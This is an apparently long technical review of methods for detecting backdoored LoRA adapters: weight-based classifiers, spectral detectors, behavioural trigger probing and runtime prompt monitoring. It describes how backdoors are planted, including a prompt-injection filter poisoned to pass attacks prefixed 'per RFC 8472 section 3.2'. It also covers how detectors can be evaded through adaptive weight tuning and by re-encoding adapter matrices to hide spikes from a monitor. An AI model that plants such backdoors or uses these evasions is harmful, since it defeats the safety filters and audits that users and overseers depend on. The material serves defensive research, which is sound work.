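To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues created PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. It covers several model families, LoRA and four of its variants, and ranks from 8 to 2048. The researchers drew random samples from a dataset, trained clean adapters on some of them, and poisoned 5% of the examples in others to make backdoored adapters. Both groups are therefore trained for the same task, so a classifier can't simply use the task to tell them apart. The researchers also kept backdoors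 that work only part of the time, because these can still do harm.

The discussion below refers to four attacks on news and review classifiers. RIPPLES uses a rare word as the trigger, and InsertSent uses a fixed sentence. Syntactic rewrites the input in a particular sentence structure, while StyleBkd rewrites it in biblical prose. The last two have no fixed string that an auditor could search for.

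On Llama-2-7B, PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% across eleven combinations of dataset and attack, and its lowest AUROC was 0.984. It also did much better than four older detectors, most of them designed for models that output a label rather than free text. The best of these, MNTD, runs a set of test queries through the model and classifies its internal responses. MNTD reached 88% accuracy on a review classifier and 51% on an instruction-following model, compared with 99% and 100% for PEFTGuard. PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy when trained on only 100 adapters from the collection, and 100% when trained on 200.

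Each of these results comes from a classifier trained on one kind of attack and tested on other adapters with the same kind of attack. The results show that the backdoored and clean adapters in PADBench differ in their weights. But PADBench has little of the variety of a hub, which contains adapters by thousands of people with different data, software and habits.

### Twenty numbers from one layer

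The detector in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* is far smaller. In the paper's current version it works as follows:

1. Take the updates to the four attention matrices in layer 21.
2. Find the singular values of each update from the small r by r matrix instead of the full product.
3. Compute the five statistics for each of the four matrices, which gives 20 features.
4. Standardise each feature by subtracting its average in the calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation.
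5. Multiply each feature by a learned weight, add a constant, and convert the total t into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is logistic regression.
6. Flag the adapter if the result is above a threshold chosen on part of the calibration set.

The researchers did this separately for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Each calibration set had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and each test set had 50 clean and 50 poisoned. The detector classified all the test adapters correctly.

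Fifty clean adapters are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate were 5.8%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.942⁵⁰) of seeing no false positives among 50. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 6%, and the same limit applies to the share of backdoors that the detector misses. Pooling the three models gives no errors in 150 and lowers the limit to about 2%, provided that the three detectors have the same error rate. Even a 2% rate would produce many false alarms on a large hub.

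The main doubt is about the variety of attacks tested, which a bigger test of the same kind wouldn't remove. The calibration and test adapters had the same two kinds of trigger, rare words and particular phrases or contexts, so the test measures how well the detector recognises new examples of the kinds of attack it was calibrated on.

The choice of layer may also have helped. The researchers compared several layers and ranks using a composite score of how well the layer separates clean from poisoned cases. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less, with layer 21 scoring 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. The rank results weaken the claim in the paper's first version that a backdoor would blend into the update at ranks above 16.

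But the layer comparison refers to a single "finetuned layer" in each adapter, and the first version states that all its adapters target layer 21. This suggests that the researchers trained each adapter on only one layer. If so, the detector always examined the only layer that could contain the backdoor. Many public adapters modify every layer, and this experiment doesn't show that their backdoors would be visible in layer 21.

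No single signature works for every base model. Norms were generally the weakest features, and a high value of the same feature could indicate a poisoned adapter in one model and a clean one in another. The researchers also averaged the five statistics over each of 2,104 adapters and compared the resulting profiles. Two adapters for the same base model had an average cosine similarity of 0.322, against −0.154 for adapters with different base models. Poisoned adapters still resembled each other more than they resembled clean ones. An auditor would therefore need a separate calibration set for each model family, including backdoored adapters trained for the purpose.

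The first version of the paper used a simpler method, which other researchers have since compared with their own detectors. It added the four attention updates together and computed the five statistics once, for a Llama model only. It correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. Kurtosis and energy concentration received about 80% of the total weight, so the shape of the update counted for much more than its size. The version's worked example may be unreliable because its numbers are inconsistent. The adapter's top singular value is 8.5 and makes up 92% of the sum of its singular values, which implies a sum of about 9.2. The example gives a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but a Frobenius norm cannot exceed that sum.

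### One spectrum for each attention head

Adding updates together, or summarising a large matrix with five numbers, can hide a small local change. Z-PEFT, the detector by Pitzalis and colleagues, keeps more of the structure. Each attention block divides its work among parallel heads, and each head uses its own set of rows in the query and value matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, with 128 rows each. Z-PEFT takes the rows of B that belong to head h and computes the spectrum of

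ΔW_h = B_h A

for every head separately.

Suppose, for example, that a rank-16 update acts on all 32 heads along the same sixteen input directions, with a strength of 0.25 for each direction in each head. A backdoor then raises one of these strengths to 0.75 in one head. Within that head, energy concentration rises from 0.0625 to 0.167. In the whole matrix, the singular value for each direction is the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across the heads. Fifteen singular values stay at 1.41 and the sixteenth rises to only 1.58, so energy concentration rises from 0.0625 to 0.069. The change is obvious in the head's own spectrum but could easily be mistaken for noise in the spectrum of the whole matrix.

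Z-PEFT describes each head's spectrum with 16 numbers. Eight are the largest singular values, and the others include the update's size, concentration, entropy and effective rank, and the kurtosis of the singular values. The detector computes these for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two, then feeds them all to a logistic regression. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 32 layers × 3 updates × 32 heads × 16 numbers = 49,152 numbers per adapter. PEFTGuard uses about 22,000 times as many.

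Z-PEFT's smaller inputs make it practical to train on many kinds of adapter at once. In one experiment with 850 training adapters, PEFTGuard's inputs would have needed about 3.3 TiB of memory, while Z-PEFT's whole feature file took up 164 MiB. Z-PEFT finished training in 31 minutes. PEFTGuard had to load adapters from disk during training and completed almost three passes through the data before reaching the 24-hour limit that Pitzalis and colleagues set.

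With 49,152 features and only 850 examples, a linear classifier can fit nearly any set of labels, including random ones. Z-PEFT discourages this by penalising large weights, but only tests on other adapters can show whether the classifier has learned a real difference between backdoored and clean adapters. When the test adapters were new examples of configurations already in the training set, the AUROC was 0.9986. The most important features varied with the attack, and there was again no sign of a mark common to all backdoors. Concentration and kurtosis mattered most for RIPPLES, while another measure of how many directions an update uses was more important for a backdoor in AdaLoRA adapters.

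### Attacks missing from the calibration set

An attacker can choose a trigger that is absent from any calibration set. Pitzalis and colleagues simulated this by training Z-PEFT on one attack and testing it on another, using PADBench adapters for news classification. Sun and colleagues had already run the same experiment with PEFTGuard. Each table cell gives the AUROC for Z-PEFT, then for PEFTGuard. The PEFTGuard values follow Sun's original layout because the training and test attacks appear to be swapped in the *Z-PEFT* paper's copy.

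| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
| RIPPLES | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

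Both detectors are almost perfect when they are trained and tested on the same attack. Across the twelve pairs where the attacks differ, Z-PEFT averages 0.87 and PEFTGuard 0.82, with Z-PEFT doing better on eight. Z-PEFT's lowest score, 0.601, comes from training on sentence structures and testing on rare words, and means that it ranks a backdoored adapter above a clean one only about six times in ten. Its highest, 0.996, comes from training on biblical style and testing on sentence structures, perhaps because both attacks rewrite the whole input. An auditor facing an unknown attack can't tell in advance which of these results to expect.

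Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the older spectral method, which averaged 0.48 on mismatched attacks, slightly worse than guessing. It hardly worked on these adapters even when trained and tested on the same attack, scoring 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd, so unfamiliar attacks alone don't explain the low average.

The comparison used the first version of that method, which has five features from layer 21, while the current version has 20 features. PADBench provides only query and value updates, so the method added together two matrices instead of the four its designers used. They had also chosen layer 21 for a different Llama model with 28 layers, and the one tested here has 32. The result is good evidence that the first version doesn't carry over to other settings without recalibration, but it doesn't show how well the current version would do.

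Training on several attacks at once helps. Z-PEFT scored between 0.910 and 0.989, averaging 0.943, when it was trained on three of the four attacks and tested on the remaining one. PEFTGuard averaged 0.840 in the same test, but the 24-hour limit had cut its training short. Sun and colleagues had earlier obtained between 0.922 and 0.993 on the same four held-out attacks, averaging 0.963. They used a training objective that pulls adapters of the same class together, and then averaged the weights of three classifiers. Z-PEFT's advantage over PEFTGuard in this setting may therefore be mostly that it needs less computation.

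Training a detector on a broader mix of adapters does not guarantee that it will work on unfamiliar ones either. Pitzalis and colleagues trained a detector on adapters for several datasets, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants, leaving out one group at a time. For one attack on an instruction-following model, the AUROC was 1.000 when the training set included that attack and 0.635 when it did not.

Detectors handled unfamiliar ranks much better. When the researchers held out one rank of a single attack and trained on the others, the AUROC stayed at 0.96 or above. Detectors also transferred well among LoRA, QLoRA, DoRA and LoRA+, a variant that trains A and B at different learning rates.

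AdaLoRA was the exception. Z-PEFT scored 0.263 on AdaLoRA adapters when its training set had none, and PEFTGuard, trained only on ordinary LoRA, scored 0.000. A score of zero means that PEFTGuard rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. Reversing its scores would have separated the two groups perfectly, but an auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that. Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is AdaLoRA's changing ranks during training. An auditor can at least read the adapter type from the file and decline to score types that the calibration set doesn't cover.

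PADBench also contains only query and value updates, and Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to the other attention matrices or to the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately between attention blocks. However, Sun and colleagues got perfect results with all four attention matrices on one attack. If an adapter also changes feed-forward layers, a clean score from any of these detectors does not cover those changes.

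### From a ranking to a decision

A detector's threshold can fail on a new attack even when its AUROC is good. When PEFTGuard was trained on StyleBkd and tested on Syntactic, its AUROC was 0.849, so it still tended to rank backdoored adapters above clean ones. But its accuracy was 50%, which is what a detector gets on a balanced test set by giving every adapter the same label. PEFTGuard's accuracy was below 60% in nine of the twelve pairs where the training and test attacks differed.

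Z-PEFT's much better accuracy figures, 89% to 97% for the four held-out attacks, depend on information that no auditor would have. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flags as many adapters as there are backdoored ones in the test set. If the set contains 50 backdoored adapters, for example, the detector flags the 50 with the highest scores. The researchers acknowledge that these figures measure how separable the scores are, and that real use would require choosing a threshold without knowing how common backdoors are.

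A more realistic test would set the threshold using only clean adapters, for example so that 1% of them exceed it, and then count how many backdoored adapters exceed it. Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.94 may catch very different shares of backdoors at a false positive rate of 1%. The clean adapters would also have to resemble the ones people upload, including those with unusual ranks, unusual training recipes or partly broken files.

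### Adapters altered to avoid detection

So far the attackers have made no effort to hide their backdoors. Sun and colleagues tried adding random noise to the weights of backdoored review classifiers, and PEFTGuard still flagged every one. Moderate noise lowered the adapters' accuracy on normal reviews from 97.1% to 94.7% and the attack success rate from 99.9% to 98.8%. Doubling the noise reduced them to 64.6% and 79.3%, so an uploader who relied on noise would ruin the adapter before evading detection. However, these results cover only backdoored adapters, so a classifier that flagged every noisy adapter would have done equally well.

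Random noise is also an easy test, because it isn't aimed at the detector. Sun and colleagues then simulated an uploader who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data and adjusts the adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. In one setting, the real PEFTGuard missed 65% of these backdoored adapters. The adapters still classified 97.1% of normal reviews correctly, and their backdoors worked on 79% of triggered inputs. The weaker backdoor is a drawback for the attacker, and a considerable one in the researchers' view, but few users would accept an adapter whose backdoor works that often.

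There is no comparable test for the spectral detectors. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* and Pitzalis and colleagues both leave open whether the detectors would catch an adapter deliberately trained to have an ordinary-looking spectrum. Li and colleagues report that, in a further test, PEFTGuard detected none of the adapters from a later attack designed to make backdoored weights resemble clean ones.

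## What does running the model with the adapter reveal?

An adapter that loads separately lets the auditor run a controlled experiment. The auditor runs a prompt through the base model, then loads the adapter and runs the same prompt again. Only the adapter has changed, so it accounts for any difference in the result. With a merged checkpoint or a full fine-tune, the auditor needs the exact base model to make this comparison.

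Language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, weighted by probability, so two runs of the same model can produce different replies. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this randomness. Comparing token probabilities is more sensitive than comparing greedy replies, because an adapter that raises a harmful token from 1% to 20% may leave the greedy reply unchanged. Once two replies diverge, each run continues from different text. An auditor can avoid this in long replies by feeding the model the same fixed text with and without the adapter and comparing the probabilities at every position. The auditor can compare internal activations the same way, even on ordinary text.

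Most of the differences will be the adapter's advertised changes. To look for a backdoor, the auditor can add a suspicious phrase to the prompts and measure its effect with the adapter on and off. Suppose an adapter turns a model into a filter for malicious prompts. Adding the phrase cuts the share of malicious prompts that the model catches from 92% to 5% with the adapter on, but only from 60% to 58% with it off. The phrase barely affects the base model, so the sensitivity to it must come from the adapter.

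Running the model exposes a backdoor only if the auditor tries the right phrase, because a backdoored adapter can behave just like a clean one until its trigger appears. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token phrases, and testing a thousand of them per second would take about 32,000 years. If the auditor instead tries 3,000 ordinary prompts and gets no bad reply, they can be 95% confident that the backdoor fires on fewer than about one in a thousand such prompts. But an attacker sends the trigger on purpose, so a backdoor that rarely fires in ordinary use can still be dangerous. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, the current version of the paper on the 20-feature spectral detector, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) say they don't run the model because the trigger is unknown.

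### A filter with a hidden exception

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a May 2026 preprint by Travis Lelle, tests how much a short list of guesses can reveal. Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct into a filter that labels each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model disregard its instructions. The training set has 546 examples and the test set has 116, of which 60 are injections. Most of the adapters have rank 16, and all of them modify both the attention and the feed-forward matrices.

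To install a backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injections, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, labelled the copies BENIGN and added them to the training set. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Anyone who knows the phrase can then get an attack past the filter.

| Poisoned examples added | Attack success rate | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
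|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31% | 94.5% |
| 19 | 56% | 95.4% |
| 22 | 69% | 96.8% |
| 23 | 92% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% |

The rows from 15 to 23 are averages over three training runs, and the others are single runs. On 116 ordinary prompts, the adapter with 50 poisoned examples gets one more answer wrong than the clean adapter, so a user who checks only accuracy has no reason to suspect anything.

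The paper describes 25 poisoned examples as 4.2% of the training set, but 25 is 4.6% of the original 546 examples, or 4.4% of the enlarged set of 571. The 4.2% figure fits 23 examples, the number at which Lelle elsewhere says backdoors become reliable.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the model and the adapter. On Qwen 2.5 7B, seven poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 66%, and fifteen gave 96%. A rank-8 adapter for the 1.5B model reached only 53% with 25 examples, although it performed the filter's ordinary task as well as the other adapters.

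### Which phrases set it off

Lelle had expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as "a technical authority followed by a section number", and tested this with 42 prefixes in ten categories. Lelle then used nearly the same list on Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the share of injections that got past one backdoored adapter for each model. Both adapters were trained with 25 poisoned examples.

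| Prefix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 97% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| An RFC without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Another technical authority, with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Another technical authority, without one | 16% | 59% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 27% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 48% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 22% |

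On Qwen, the string "RFC" triggers the backdoor, and the structure around it has little effect. A bare RFC number usually triggers it, but an ISO citation with the same kind of section number usually doesn't. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation. The term is slightly loose, because lower-case "rfc" also triggered the backdoor every time in the adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, and a model may split "rfc" into different tokens from "RFC".

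This broad response to RFCs develops as the backdoor gets stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations worked 26% of the time. With a weak backdoor, the model is therefore closer to having memorised the exact string, so a similar guess is less likely to activate it.

In the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors, prefixes beginning with "per" let 84% to 90% of injections through, while the rest let through 6% to 10%. The model had attached the backdoor to the first word of the trigger. One of Lelle's nonsense controls, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked at least 85% of the time, apparently because "perfunctory" and the trigger start with the same token in Llama. The upper-case "PER" hardly worked. Lelle has no firm explanation for why identical training data tied the backdoor to different words in the two models, so an auditor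 can't predict which part of a phrase will activate it.

### Scoring an adapter with a list of prefixes

Lelle's behavioural detector turns such tests into a score. The auditor puts each prefix p in front of the 60 test injections and records r_p, the share that the filter labels BENIGN. Two statistics summarise the results for m prefixes:

mean_attack_rate = (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m

outlier_gap = (the largest r_p) − mean_attack_rate

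Suppose the auditor tries ten prefixes. If one lets 60% of injections through and the others let none, the mean rate is 0.06 and the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 0.54. The large gap indicates a narrow backdoor. If all ten prefixes let every injection through, the gap is zero, and the auditor can detect the problem only from the mean, which is 1.0.

The main list had 21 prefixes: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical authorities, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. Lelle calculated both statistics for 34 adapters, four clean and 30 trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Lelle then removed prefixes from the list to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. The last two columns show how many backdoored adapters scored above all four clean ones.

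| Prefixes on the list | AUROC, outlier_gap | AUROC, mean_attack_rate | Caught by outlier_gap | Caught by mean_attack_rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, since any RFC citation is close enough. Without an RFC citation, the detector misses only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors are unreliable anyway. It still catches adapters with stronger backdoors because they also respond a little to other citations. With one ISO prefix, for example, more than a third of injections got through.

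The thresholds carried over to other base models without adjustment. Lelle had set the outlier_gap threshold at 0.025 for the 20-prefix list. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the one clean adapter scored 0.016 and the six poisoned ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter scored 0.012 and the three poisoned ones scored between 0.17 and 0.60. The paper also concludes that the detector carries over to other ranks, but it reports attack success rates for ranks 8 and 32, not the values of either statistic.

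The false positive rate is much less certain than it appears from the AUROC. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of the four could exceed it. Even if none of four new clean adapters exceeded the threshold, the false positive rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The threshold of 0.025 also leaves very little margin. A single prefix that lets through two of the 60 injections has a rate of 0.033, which is enough to exceed the threshold if the other prefixes let through almost none.

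This seems to have happened in a later experiment, where a clean Qwen adapter had an outlier_gap of 0.031. Lelle used 45 prefixes there, and a longer list gives more chances for one high value. An auditor would need to set the threshold again for each list, using many more clean adapters.

The filter is also unusually easy to score because it has two possible outputs and the dangerous mistake is obvious. For an adapter that writes code or summarises case notes, the auditor would first have to decide what counts as a bad reply. Lelle also puts every test phrase at the start of the prompt, so these experiments don't show how the detector handles a trigger that works only in the middle of a document.

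### A trigger with no near neighbours

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is longer and consists mostly of common words. With 25 poisoned examples, the three adapters had attack success rates of 82%, 90% and 67%. In the first adapter, changing A7X to A7Z or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the rate only to 78%, while writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. No category of unrelated prefixes exceeded 3% in any of the three adapters. The model seems to have learned a combination of several words, perhaps because the phrase has no single rare word to attach the backdoor to.

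When the list contained neither the trigger nor a variant of it, outlier_gap failed to separate the backdoored adapters, which scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, from a clean one, which scored 0.029. Mean_attack_rate did slightly better, at 0.014, 0.008 and 0.019 for the backdoored adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. With a threshold of 0.008, it catches two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third is exactly at the threshold. These differences are tiny, since a rate of 0.008 is 12 errors in 1,500 tests and 0.004 is six.

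An auditor could search for triggers instead of relying on a fixed list. Lelle tested this in a small trial, using a search adapted from an older method called Neural Cleanse. The search starts with 64 random six-token prefixes, measures how strongly each one pushes the filter from INJECTION towards BENIGN, and improves the best by changing one token at a time. It perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. The paper describes the backdoored adapters as fully effective, but they were trained with 15 poisoned examples, a level at which its results show an average success rate of only 31%. Lelle has not reported how well the search works on the alternative trigger, where the fixed list is weakest.

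The same trial tested STRIP, another older method, which mixes other text into a triggered input and checks whether the answer stays unusually stable, as a trigger is supposed to make it. In this trial, the clean adapters kept answering INJECTION while the backdoored ones changed their answers. The standard score therefore ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one, giving an AUROC of 0.

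### The same adapters, judged by their weights

Lelle also built a weight-only detector, which can be compared directly with the behavioural test on the same adapters. For each of the 196 updates in an adapter, it divides the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes, so it is high when training has changed some matrices much more than others. Computing the score takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, while the behavioural test with 21 prefixes needs 1,260 runs of the model.

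On the 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this score had an AUROC of 1.000. It also detected all six adapters that at least one behavioural statistic had missed without RFC prefixes. Measures of spectral concentration did little better than chance, at 0.52 to 0.64, although the first version of the spectral detector had depended heavily on energy concentration.

The scores separate clean from backdoored adapters only narrowly. Clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119, so the gap between the groups is only about a third as wide as the range of the clean scores. It also isn't clear that the score measures a backdoor. Adapters with three and five poisoned examples scored 1.060 and 1.101, above every clean adapter, although their attack success rate was zero. The score may instead reflect contradictory training examples. The paper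 doesn't include a control for this, such as an adapter trained on the same phrases with correct labels.

The result did not carry over to other base models:

| Base model | Clean / poisoned adapters | AUROC, standard deviation of sizes | AUROC, average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

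On the 7B model, none of the 19 features that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70. An adapter's score depended more on the random seed, which sets the starting weights, the choice of poisoned examples and the training order, than on the number of poisoned examples. Changing the number under one seed moved the score by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, while changing the seed at a fixed number moved it by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶. In a comment on the Hugging Face page for *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, someone who appears to be Lelle reports that the AUROC returned to 1.000 on a 14B Qwen model. The comment doesn't include the number of adapters, so it's hard to tell whether the 7B model is an exception.

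The Llama result is weak evidence because there are only six adapters. A feature unrelated to poisoning would still place all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in twenty, so about one of the 19 features should do so by luck. Four did, but they measure closely related things.

Thresholds also failed to carry over between ranks, even on the same base model. The score separated clean from poisoned adapters at ranks 8 and 32, again with three of each. But under the threshold from rank 16, all six adapters at rank 8 would have passed as clean and all six at rank 32 would have been flagged as poisoned. An auditor can work around this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and using a threshold set for that rank, but this requires a set of clean adapters for every combination of base model and rank.

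Running the model also helped to locate the backdoor. Lelle ran one backdoored adapter on 30 triggered injections and replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the outputs of the attention value matrix never reduced it below 47%. In this adapter, most of the backdoor's effect passed through the feed-forward layers. The experiment compares only one pair of adapters, but it is a reason for caution about detectors that read only the attention updates, as PEFTGuard and the spectral detectors do.

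### Rejecting an input instead of an adapter

An operator who can't find the trigger in advance can still try to catch it when someone uses it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each prompt as it arrives and rejects suspicious ones before the model replies. The monitor uses Ax, the r numbers that A produces from the input x before B expands them. The researchers found that a trigger tends to make Ax spike at a few tokens, while an ordinary prompt produces more even values.

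For each matrix that the adapter modifies, which they call a site, LoRAScan measures the size of Ax at every token of the prompt. If M is the largest value and ā is the average, the spike score is

s = M log(1 + M/ā)

If every token in a 20-token prompt has size 2, the score is 2 × ln 2, or 1.39. If one token's size rises to 6, the average becomes 2.2 and the score rises to 7.89. If all twenty rise to 6, the score is 4.16, so a concentrated spike raises the score more than a general increase does.

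Before deployment, the operator calibrates the monitor on 40 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions:

1. Compute s for every prompt at every site, then find the mean and standard deviation at each site.
2. Keep the 5% of sites with the smallest standard deviations. An adapter with 224 sites would keep about 11.
3. At each of these sites, subtract the mean from s and divide by the standard deviation. The average over the sites is the prompt's overall score.
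4. Find the median of the 40 overall scores, and the median distance of the scores from it.
5. Set the threshold at the median plus 4.45 times that distance. For scores that follow a bell curve, this is three standard deviations above the middle.

The monitor computes the overall score of each new prompt and rejects it if the score exceeds the threshold. This takes one pass through the model, about 30 milliseconds. The operator does not need a known trigger or a collection of labelled adapters.

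Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark. The adapters cover five models with 7 to 13 billion weights (DeepSeek, Llama 2, Llama 3, OpenChat and Vicuna). For each model, the adapters combine five attacks with three hidden behaviours: complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and inserting negative remarks. Some attacks are triggered by a single word or phrase. One requires several words in a set order, and another plants several independent triggers in the same adapter.

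LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts. The next-best method that rejects prompts, ONION, rejected 72.1% by looking for words that make the text less fluent. LoRAScan's performance depends largely on which sites it monitors. Monitoring every site caught 81%, a random 5% of sites caught 55%, and the last adapted layer alone caught 12%.

The monitor also rejected 3.41% of clean prompts, roughly thirty times the rate of about 0.1% that the threshold implies. At that rate, a service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day would wrongly refuse about 3,400 of them. On Llama 2 with the negative-remark backdoor, the monitor rejected 7.3%. Calibration used only 40 prompts, which is very few for estimating a one-in-a-thousand event. Step 2 probably adds to the error because it picks the sites that happened to vary least on those same 40 prompts, and so tends to underestimate how much they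 normally vary. Calibrating on more prompts, taken from the adapter's actual task, might reduce false rejections.

Every adapter in the test had a backdoor, so the results don't show how often LoRAScan would reject prompts sent to a clean adapter. For the same reason, a rejected prompt isn't yet proof that the adapter is malicious.

Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to suppress the spikes. A simpler evasion may exist, because Ax depends on how the uploader encodes the update. An uploader who knows which direction in Ax responds to the trigger could re-encode A and B to shrink that direction a hundredfold without changing BAx. The spike in Ax would mostly disappear, but the backdoor would still work. Nobody appears to have tested this on LoRAScan. Measuring BAx, the output of B, would prevent this evasion. Obidov and colleagues tested that signal for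 a different reason, and it caught 92.26% of triggered prompts, with about the same number of false positives.

### After a merge

Obidov and colleagues argue that merging an adapter into the base model dilutes a backdoor's signal, citing the weaker results of defences that treat the two as one system. This evidence is indirect because none of the detectors in the comparison measures activations inside a merged model. ONION uses only the text of the prompt, and the other two use the model's confidence and its refusals.

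An auditor who still has A should be able to measure the signal after a merge. The merged model computes (W + (alpha/r)BA)x in one step and never produces Ax. But the input x to each matrix is the same as before the merge, apart from rounding, so the auditor can record x and multiply it by A separately. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and rank 16, this adds 65,536 multiplications per token to the existing 16.8 million. The auditor should first check that A belongs to the merge by subtracting the base weights and comparing the difference with (alpha/r)BA. If someone has also merged a second adapter or compressed the checkpoint, x will differ, and the auditor must recalibrate the threshold on the final model.

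An auditor who has lost A but has the base model can recover the update, with some rounding error, by subtracting the base weights from the modified ones. This gives the size of (alpha/r)BAx for any prompt but not the original size of Ax, which depended on the lost encoding, so the relevant benchmark figure is the 92.26% for the output of B. A customer who reaches the model only through an API can't record x, but the company that hosts the model can run the monitor for them.

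## Can an auditor find out what an adapter changed without knowing what to look for?

Model diffing is an attempt to turn the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into something a person can read. When it works, it produces a short list of words, such as "whale" or "chocolate", that an auditor can use to decide what to test next. An auditor with a separate adapter file already has both models, since unloading the adapter restores the base. By contrast, a list of trigger phrases helps only if one of them is close to the real trigger, and a classifier trained on labelled adapters needs examples of the attack. Neither method describes what else an adapter does.

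### From a difference to a list of words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fit the main diffing methods into three steps:

1. Compare the two models' weights, activations or output probabilities.
2. Extract a few directions from the difference at each layer.
3. Decode each direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and sort the tokens by score.

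The directions lie in the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each input token. Each attention block and feed-forward block computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model compares the vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token.

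An auditor can put any vector from the middle of the model through the same final comparison. This is the logit lens:

scores = W_U norm(h)

Here h is the vector, norm rescales it, and W_U has one row for each token. The method assumes that the later layers pass h along unchanged, which is often false. Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, with "table" stored as (0, 1) and "whale" as (1, 0). The logit lens would decode (0.1, 1) as "table". But if the later layers swapped the two coordinates, the vector would reach the output as (1, 0.1) and push the model towards "whale".

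The J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. It multiplies h by a matrix J that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. In the two-coordinate example, J would be the swap. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens estimates the matrix with less noise. It sorts activations into eight clusters, computes a matrix for each, and adds the matrices together, giving more weight to clusters with coherent readouts. The weights come from puzzles with an unstated middle step. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should reveal "heart". Petrowitsch and colleagues use lenses fitted to the base model, so an auditor needs only one set for all the adapters built on that base.

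### The strongest directions in the update

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take their directions from the SVD of the update, which pairs each input direction with an output direction. They use only the last matrix of each attention and feed-forward block, because these matrices write directly into the residual stream. From each matrix they keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, for a total of 1,280 in a 32-layer model.

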